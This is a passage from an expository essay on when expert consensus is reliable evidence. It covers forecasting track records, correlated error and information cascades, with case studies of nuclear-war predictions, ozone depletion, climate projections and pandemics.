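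Other measures of standing have predicted accuracy no better. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects 89 correlations from earlier research. Two are between accuracy and the h-index, which measures how many heavily cited papers a researcher has written. One study found no relationship, and the other found that researchers with a higher h-index were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.15). For level of education, the correlations with accuracy were 0.13 and 0.03.

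Fame may be a reason to be wary of an expert's forecasts. In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* data, experts who were more in demand with the media, governments and businesses tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Fame could make people surer of themselves, or producers may prefer guests who sound certain. Either way, the experts the public hears from are unusually confident.

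The best sign of a good forecaster is a record of good forecasts. When researchers randomly split the Good Judgment Project's questions into two sets, forecasters' accuracy on one set had a correlation of 0.75 with their accuracy on the other. The correlation between people's rankings from one year to the next was lower, around 0.4, but past rankings were still a better guide to accuracy than anything listed on a CV.

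### Select crowds

Relying on one person is risky, even if that person has a good record. Whoever comes first in a large field is usually both skilled and lucky, and the luck doesn't last. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists whose forecasts the *Wall Street Journal* collected for the second half of 2005. Sohn's forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

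The usual alternative is to average everybody. If one economist forecasts inflation two points too high and another forecasts it one point too low, their average is only half a point too high. Most of the benefit comes from the first few people. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a classroom exercise in which students guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. The correct answer is $69. A single student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from ten to fifty.

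Mannes, Soll and Larrick combined the two approaches. Their "select crowd" method ranks people by past accuracy and takes a simple average of the top few. The ranking can be rough, because averaging dilutes the errors of anyone who ranked high by luck. The method also leaves out the people who do worst. They tested it on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. An average of three to six people consistently beat the person with the best record, and did at least as well as the average of the whole group. In the published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), the ten economists with the best results over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and adding more economists made the forecast worse.

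Forecasts of world events show the same pattern. Budescu and Chen's *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* used 1,233 people's forecasts of nearly 200 events. It found that giving weight only to people who had improved the group's past forecasts worked better than a plain average. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), found that small groups of superforecasters outperformed groups of ordinary forecasters three times as large.

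These results support relying on the consensus of an elite chosen for its forecasting scores. Economists can be ranked on their inflation forecasts after a year or two because a new figure comes out every month, but nobody has a comparable record on slow catastrophes. Without such records, an organiser who picks a small panel of eminent people loses some of the benefit of a large crowd and does not get a group selected for accuracy.

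### Taking sides and feeling sure

"Myside bias" is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's existing views. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed experiments on it and found that it had very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, Americans were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to agree that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. The more intelligent participants showed about as large a double standard as the rest.

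The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that skill with numbers can make the bias worse. They showed some participants a table in which a rash improved for 223 of the 298 patients who used a skin cream and 107 of the 128 who did not. The first number is larger, but the rates are 75% and 84%, so the cream seems to do harm. Numerate people were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of gun control on crime. Many gave the answer that suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate.

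When Emil Persson and colleagues tried to replicate that last result in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), they found little support for the claim that numeracy widens the gap. Some of the original pattern also has an innocent explanation, since a person with good reasons to doubt a result ought to check the arithmetic more carefully. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that ability offers little protection. So a gifted group whose members share a political outlook could agree about a danger because the conclusion suits all of them.

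Responsibility for serious decisions doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence either. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. Almost all of the officials were overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time, which is worse than the 70% that Tetlock reported for political experts. A couple of minutes of training made their judgements noticeably better, so the problem was partly that nobody had shown them how wrong they tended to be.

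### Eminent predictions of nuclear war

Nobody appears to have scored a panel of eminent thinkers on their forecasts of slow catastrophes. The record consists of individual statements, many of them remembered because they were wrong. The best known is by C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former physicist who had held senior civil service posts. In December 1960 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if the arms race continued and more countries acquired nuclear weapons, accident, folly or madness would set some of them off. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, and he called this a certainty.

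Snow's claim was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and its conditions were largely met. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the world's stockpile of warheads nearly doubled over the decade. Yet no nuclear weapon exploded except in deliberate tests.

Herman Kahn, a physicist by training and a leading nuclear strategist, made a similar prediction in 1960. He wrote that without more serious thought about strategy, there would be a cataclysm before 2000, and perhaps even before 1965. Kahn worked on the subject full time, so the error was not confined to outsiders. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 is an unusually clear case of elite consensus, since ten of its eleven signatories eventually won a Nobel Prize. It was more careful than Kahn, warning that any future world war would certainly involve nuclear weapons but giving no date for such a war. No world war has followed,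 so the prediction remains untested.

Snow's defenders can reply that the world was lucky. Four weeks after the speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. The Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962. If the risk had been 10% a year, the world would still have had a 35% chance of getting through the decade safely, so a safe decade would do little to discredit someone who had warned of such a risk.

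But Snow claimed certainty, and luck is a much weaker defence of that. Suppose that in 1960 someone thought two estimates of the chance of a nuclear explosion within ten years, 99% and 20%, were equally likely to be right. A decade without an explosion had a 1% chance under the first estimate and an 80% chance under the second, so by the end of 1970 that person should have favoured the second by 80 to 1. Even a 20% chance would have justified nearly everything Snow wanted governments to do.

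## When is agreement among many able people evidence?

Snow and Kahn each spoke for himself, and a planner would normally give more weight to a warning that many able people agree on. How much more depends mainly on how likely they are to make the same mistake. Probability theory can quantify this, and even a small chance of a shared mistake makes a large difference.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

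In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right. Suppose also that each member is more likely than not to choose the right one, and that their mistakes are independent, so one member's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. Condorcet showed that the majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

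If judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority in a group of three is right 78.4% of the time (all three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time). In a group of 15, the majority is right about 95% of the time, even though each judge is no more accurate than before.

If judges are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right 21% of the time. People with generally good judgement can still be right less than half the time on the cases that matter most. The border specialists in Tetlock's long-range study, for example, predicted only 37% of the changes that happened. If each had had an independent 37% chance of predicting each change, a majority of 15 would have predicted about 15% of them. A majority vote among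 cautious experts can therefore miss more disasters than the average expert does.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Independence is hard to achieve because forecasters who share data, training or incentives tend to be wrong together. This is correlated error. The usual measure is ρ (rho), the correlation between two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

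Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error (roughly, its typical squared size) by n. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, averaging instead multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The group is then only as good as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. The next table gives this effective number for several group sizes.

| Experts consulted | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
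|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 15 experts' numerical estimates is about as accurate as the average of 2.9 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number above about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses this equivalence and finds that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Majority votes have a similar ceiling. In one standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial), if each judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the majority is right at most about 77% of the time however many judges vote, which is slightly less often than a majority of three equally accurate independent judges.

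Real panels seem to be at least this correlated. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels of at least ten experts who had answered questions with known answers. Because experts estimating the same thing tend to give similar answers, Cooke compared where the truth fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If that figure can stand in for ρ, a panel of this kind, however large, is worth at most about 2.6 independent experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that judges agree much more in some fields than in others, though it also suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

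### A unanimous warning

Bayes' theorem shows how correlated error affects the strength of a warning as evidence. Suppose that before anyone speaks, a planner puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each of ten experts gives a warning 70% of the time if the disaster is real and 30% of the time if it is not. A single warning is therefore 7/3 times as likely if the disaster is real, and it raises the planner's probability to about 21%.

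If the experts are independent, ten warnings multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times, or by about 4,784 in total. The odds become 532 to 1, a probability of about 99.8%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false premise, which makes them warn whether or not the disaster is real. The probability of ten warnings is now:

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 7.7%, if the disaster is real.
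- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 5.0%, if it is not.

Ten warnings are only about 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so they raise the probability from 10% to about 15%. That is less than a single independent warning would justify, because ten independent experts would all warn of a real disaster only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). When all ten do agree, the shared premise is the more likely explanation.

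Much smaller risks of a shared premise still do damage.

| Chance of a shared false premise | Probability of disaster after ten warnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 76% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 15% |

In this example, nine warnings out of ten would be much stronger evidence than ten, raising the probability to 99%, because the shared premise would have made all ten experts warn. This result depends partly on that assumption, since a real shared premise might persuade nine people and leave one unconvinced. But the planner is still right to ask how often experts of this kind would all agree if they were thinking separately.

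The same arithmetic applies to reassurance, which matters more for disasters that nobody expects. If ten independent experts all gave no warning, the probability of disaster would fall from 10% to about 1 in 43,000. If there were a 5% chance that all ten were silent because of a shared premise, it would fall only to 6.7%. A planner who ignored that chance would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 3,000.

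### Information cascades

Experts can come to share an error by learning sensibly from one another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined a queue of people who each face the same yes-or-no choice in turn. Each person has one private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are deciding whether to sign a public warning, and that at the start the danger is as likely to be real as not.

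Ann decides whether to sign the warning using only her own evidence. Bob can infer her evidence from her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both sign, Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did too, so she should sign even if her own evidence points the other way. Nobody can therefore learn anything about her evidence from her signature. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand signatures may reflect the evidence of only two people.

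If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first. When each piece of evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the queue eventually settles on the right answer is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, so about a quarter of cascades are wrong. People who ignored one another would each be right 70% of the time, and a majority vote among 15 of them would be right 95% of the time. The queue loses most of that benefit because later choices soon stop adding evidence. There is a 79% chance that the first two people's choices determine everyone else's.

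Putting the best-informed person first makes the outcome worse. If Ann's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob copies her regardless of his own evidence, and the entire queue's choices depend on hers. The 2021 review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, as judges in some United States Navy courts still do. Organisers of open letters, by contrast, often look for famous signatories first.

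Stubborn people, by contrast, can help. If Bob were slightly overconfident and always followed his own evidence when it conflicted with Ann's, the queue's chance of being right would rise from 75% to 81%. Overconfidence that worsens an expert's own scores can make the group more accurate, because it reveals more of the evidence to others.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments that support the model, in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own evidence. The model assumes, however, that people see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. If each person could see all the earlier evidence, people who chose later would almost certainly be right. Cascades are also much less likely when people can give finely graded answers, such as probabilities, because a move from 80% to 75% shows that someone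 has found contrary evidence. They are therefore less likely in a field whose members publish their data and argue about it than among people who only sign a statement.

### Failing in company

In a cascade, everyone is honestly trying to be right. Experts may also copy one another because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong with others. Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that when an investor ignores the crowd and thinks about the long term, people consider him rash if he succeeds and show him little mercy if he fails in the short run. Conventional wisdom, Keynes wrote, is that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

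Scharfstein and Stein modeled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, able managers get useful evidence and others get only noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. The first manager invests. The second has evidence against investing, but knows that employers will judge both managers by their choices and the results. Able managers tend to receive the same evidence, so a disagreement suggests that at least one manager is not able. If both invest and lose money, employers may conclude that the evidence would have misled anyone. The second manager therefore protects his reputation by investing too.

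Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if able managers made correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding generally does not require this. Managers want people to think their evidence pointed to whatever eventually happened. Once earlier choices have made one outcome look likely, a manager with weak evidence for the other does better to hide it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the model, managers in a long enough line are certain to end up herding, even if all their evidence is independent.

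The pressure to conform is probably greater for slow catastrophes. An investment usually succeeds or fails within a few years, but a scientist who predicts a disaster forty years from now may retire before anyone can tell whether the prediction was right. Until then, colleagues can judge it only by how reasonable it sounds. Science also rewards people who overturn accepted views, which reduces the pressure, but mostly when others can soon check their results.

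Anonymous surveys can help reveal this kind of herding, because respondents can admit doubts they would not express in public. They are much less useful for detecting cascades, because people who have joined one sincerely believe the majority is probably right.

### The same data and the same models

Experts can also make the same mistake even if they ignore one another's opinions. Cooke observes that members of a scientific panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines how a decision-maker should combine opinions that depend on shared information.

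Suppose ten experts each estimate a quantity by averaging the results of two studies, a famous one that all of them have read and one of their own. All eleven studies are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. Because the experts share half of their information, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of their ten estimates is less accurate than the average of two equally good estimates with independent errors. The experts' average gives the famous study half the total weight. Averaging the eleven studies directly would give an error variance a third as large.

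An expert who knows about the problem may be unable to correct it, because the overlap can be hard to see. Two teams may publish separate papers that rely on the same measurements, or write separate computer models that leave out the same process. Many economists shared an omission of this kind before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Diversity and social influence

The "diversity prediction theorem" quantifies how much a group benefits when its members make different errors. The squared error of the group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the group's diversity, which is the average squared distance of those estimates from the group's average.

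If one economist forecasts inflation two points too high and another forecasts it one point too low, their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Each forecast is 1.5 points from the group's average, so diversity is 2.25 and the squared error of the average forecast is 0.25. If the second economist had been one point too high instead, the individual errors would have been just as large, but diversity would have been only 0.25 and the squared error of the average forecast would have been 2.25.

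The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so it does not imply that more diversity always helps. Adding someone who guesses wildly increases diversity but also increases the average individual error, often by more. The theorem does imply that if people's estimates become more alike without becoming more accurate on average, the gap between the crowd's error and the average individual error shrinks.

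Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer to two of the questions, everyone's individual answers to another two, and nothing about other people's answers to the last two.

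Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike but hardly reduced the group's error. It also left the true value nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Ideally, six of the 12 answers would be too high and six too low, but social influence left about one fewer answer on the side that had fewer. The students' confidence nevertheless rose more than it did when they answered alone. An adviser who consulted such a group at the end would have found more agreement and confidence, with little or no improvement in accuracy.

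The experiment is limited as evidence about experts because the students saw numbers but no arguments, and the average they saw was often inaccurate. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The groups looked accurate only when Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very large guesses. For the number of murders, the geometric mean was 174.

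Other research has found that feedback can help. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) disputes the conclusion of Lorenz and colleagues, citing earlier work in which people who saw statistics or arguments from their group became more accurate than people who saw neither. Discussion also helped at Burgman's expert workshops. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They concluded that whether influence helps or harms depends on people's initial estimates as well as the structure of their network. The Zurich result is therefore stronger evidence that people can converge without learning than that they usually do.

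### Independent lines of evidence

Defenders of scientific consensus can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a consensus may rest on several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A laboratory measurement of how a gas reacts and a reading taken from a balloon could both be wrong, but a contaminated flask in the laboratory would not affect the balloon. If both lead to the same conclusion, a shared mistake is a much less plausible explanation.

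Suppose the ten experts from the earlier example now belong to separate groups that use different methods, and each group has its own independent 5% chance of relying on a false premise that makes all its members warn. All ten warn, and the planner again starts at 10%.

| How the ten experts are divided | Probability of disaster after ten warnings |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 15% |
| Two groups of five | 64% |
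| Five groups of two | 99% |

The number of experts and their individual accuracy are the same in every row. Adding another thousand experts to the single group would lower its figure from 15% towards 10%, because a group that large would almost never be unanimous without the shared premise.

New evidence can also correct a group that has settled on the wrong answer. People in a cascade know that it may rest on very little evidence, so even a modest public discovery can make them reconsider their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a queue of 1,000 people, each with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time if no evidence is made public. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release of independent evidence that is no better than a single person's, and to 98% with an average of ten such releases.

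This reply works only if the lines of evidence are independent, and researchers can lose that independence without noticing. They may check unexpected results more carefully than expected ones, and so correct only the errors that count against the accepted view. They may also interpret every instrument's readings with the same theory. For a slow catastrophe, the physical mechanism is usually much easier to test in several ways than the human response. Chemists can study a reaction both in a flask and in the atmosphere, but researchers can't repeat the twenty-first century to test how governments will respond.

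## Which slow disasters did expert consensus foresee?

Scientists used laboratory chemistry to predict damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed it, which is rare for a slow catastrophe. They were right about the cause, but for the next ten years they were wrong about where the damage would appear, how soon, and how severe it would be.

### The ozone layer

In 1971 the British chemist James Lovelock found traces of CCl₃F, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. CFCs are synthetic gases that manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators. The air held roughly as much CCl₃F as industry had ever made, so very little seemed to be removing it. Two chemists in California, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, tried to find out where it would end up. Rowland (2006) recalls in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* that neither had significant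 experience of atmospheric chemistry. Rowland had worked on radioactivity and Molina on lasers.

Sunlight, rain and oxidation clear most gases from the lower atmosphere, but they hardly affect CFCs. Molina and Rowland concluded that the molecules wander for decades until they rise to about 30 kilometres, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

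- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can destroy more ozone. On average it removes about 1,000 ozone molecules before a reaction with methane stops it, and later reactions can release it again.

Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974. They calculated that CCl₃F would last 40 to 60 years in the atmosphere and the other main CFC 75 to 150 years, and the best modern estimates still fall within those ranges. If emissions continued at their 1972 level, they expected the world to eventually lose at least 10% of its ozone.

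Five years earlier, specialists had seen no such danger. At a 1969 symposium, one listed 17 reactions as the only important ones in the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, and none involved chlorine. But specialists changed their minds quickly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, made its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976, so that year is a reasonable date for the consensus.

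Experts agreed on the mechanism of ozone depletion, but their estimates of the damage kept changing. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the academy had more than doubled its estimate, while a British government report expressed doubt that such estimates meant much. The academy then lowered its estimate in its next two reports.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
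|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland | 10% or more |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

Most of these changes came from new laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run. They mattered to anyone weighing the cost of a ban, because each 1% of ozone lost lets about 2% more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The 1984 report made the problem look less than a quarter as large as it had in 1979.

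In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. The academy's figures were for the whole world many decades ahead, so the two are not directly comparable, but no model had predicted a loss that large anywhere in the 1980s.

The models had left out chemical reactions on cloud particles. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not attack ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. Modellers had worked out how these gases react with one another, and expected chlorine to do most of its damage at 35 to 40 kilometres. But the Antarctic winter is cold enough for thin clouds to form at about half that height. The harmless compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that becomes destructive when sunlight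 returns in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and aircraft measurements supported it the following year.

All the models shared the omission, so their agreement could not reveal it. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes the discovery as essentially a lucky result of research done for another purpose. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a 2008 review of the chemistry, concludes more broadly that scientific learning can mislead policy makers, particularly when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

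Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The chief American negotiator later told the US Senate that the dangers rested "on scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick 2005). That is a slight overstatement, since Farman had already published his measurements. As the evidence of damage grew, governments tightened the treaty from a partial cut to a ban and extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

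Governments acted because of the warning and did enough to change the outcome, so nobody can check the original forecast of a 10% ozone loss. The global average loss reached only about 5%, in the early 1990s. This is the best example of a warning that prevented the harm it predicted. Without that action, the harm would almost certainly have come, because chlorine had already caused the ozone hole. In one simulation in which CFC emissions kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

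Recovery will be slow because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. The 2022 international assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Single years are a poor guide to the trend because the weather affects the size of the hole. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was one of the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects the layer to recover later this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals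 used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

### Global warming

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 or 6°C, but he expected this to take a very long time and thought it would be pleasant. The first official warning came in 1965, when scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000.

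In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to assess how carbon dioxide affects the climate. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The estimate relied heavily on models from two research groups and included an allowance for error. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave the same central estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. By then scientists could also draw on a century of measured warming and on evidence from ancient climates.

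Nine people are too few to form a consensus, even if they turn out to be right. Broad agreement on global warming came with the first IPCC reports. In 1990 the panel was certain that emissions would cause additional warming, and in 1995 it concluded that a human influence on climate was already discernible.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately past climate models projected warming. They searched the early literature for every projection that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, then added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17, the oldest from 1970. They compared each with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. A projection passed if uncertainty could explain the gap between projected and observed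 warming.

Hausfather and colleagues ran a second test to separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions. They divided each model's projected warming by its change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get the warming that the model implies at the time of doubling. For example, a model that warmed by 0.5°C for each extra watt would give a figure of 1.85°C. They calculated the same figure from observations for comparison.

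| Result for the 17 projections | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observations | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 1 |

The best-known failure on the first test is a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA. The scenario he considered most plausible projected more warming than occurred because it got future emissions wrong. It passes the second test because Hansen had the physics about right.

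Some early projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors largely cancelled out. A projection with wide uncertainty is also more likely to be counted as correct. Hausfather and colleagues scored only global average temperature, not droughts, floods or harm to people.

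Even so, the models outperformed a rule that extends the current trend, which forecasters in the XPT could not show they had done. Global temperature had been flat or falling slightly for about thirty years when the first of these projections came out, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted no warming. Some newspapers were warning of global cooling.

Scientists at the oil company Exxon reached similar results. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) examined projections in the company's internal memos and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. The projections averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, and between 63% and 83% of them proved accurate, depending on the test. Exxon had good reason to hope for a different answer, so its scientists were probably not just following a fashionable view. But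 they took some of the projections from outside research and used the same basic physics for the rest, so their agreement is not a fully independent check.

The warming has continued since these tests. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated that human activity had warmed the world by 1.36°C by 2024 and was adding 0.27°C per decade, faster than Exxon's average projection. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level, and 2025 was only slightly cooler. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen by about half since before the industrial era, so the Charney estimate for a full doubling has not yet been tested directly.

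### Do climate assessments play down the danger?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change. In their account, scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they choose the less dramatic answer when they are unsure. This tendency might be even stronger in a group that has to agree on every sentence.

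Ice provides the best evidence for this view. From 1953 to 2006, the area of Arctic sea ice in September shrank by 7.8% per decade, while the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report simulated an average decline of 2.5%. That report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because nobody could model it well. The report stated this omission in its text, but many readers saw only the range. In separate surveys, specialists gave probabilities for the ice sheets that allow for larger rises.

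Temperature projections, by contrast, have erred in both directions. Of the seven projections that failed the first test by Hausfather and colleagues, four predicted too much warming and three too little. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if nobody restrained emissions, but the next three decades brought about 0.2°C each, partly because the forcing was weaker than the panel had assumed. Its 2007 report also overstated glacier loss, wrongly claiming that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Even on sea level, the record is mixed. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of about 8 centimetres over 30 years was close to the 9 centimetres that occurred, although it had underestimated the contribution from melting ice.

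Brysse and colleagues chose examples to illustrate a tendency, whereas Hausfather and colleagues scored a complete set of projections. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that assessments can be too low when they leave out a harmful process that nobody can yet calculate, as happened with the ice sheets and the Antarctic clouds. Readers therefore have good reason to check what a range excludes, but not to add a margin to every number.

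### Pandemics

A pandemic spreads within weeks, but the conditions for one develop over decades as cities grow, air travel increases and people come into contact with more infected animals. In 1992 the US Institute of Medicine warned in *Emerging Infections* that new diseases would keep appearing. Agreement was broad by the time SARS, a coronavirus disease, had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong reviewed the research on SARS and called the combination of similar viruses in bats and the eating of exotic mammals in southern China "a time bomb". In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared within months, and the WHO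 estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Experts were right that another pandemic would come, but much of what they predicted required little expertise. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or roughly one every 25 years. At that rate, about 4% a year, the chance of at least one more within 20 years is about 56%. Specialists contributed more when they identified coronaviruses in bats as a likely source, although they could not say when an outbreak would come.

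Experts rarely gave probabilities. One exception came in 2005, when Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Medical experts were less alarmed, with a median answer of 15%, compared with 60% among experts from other fields. The virus did not start spreading this way, so the medical experts had the better Brier score (0.02 against 0.36, where lower is better), though one event proves little.

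Experts did much worse at predicting which countries would cope. The Global Health Security Index, which two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. In 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls in the world, while New Zealand and Vietnam each recorded fewer than 40 Covid-19 deaths.

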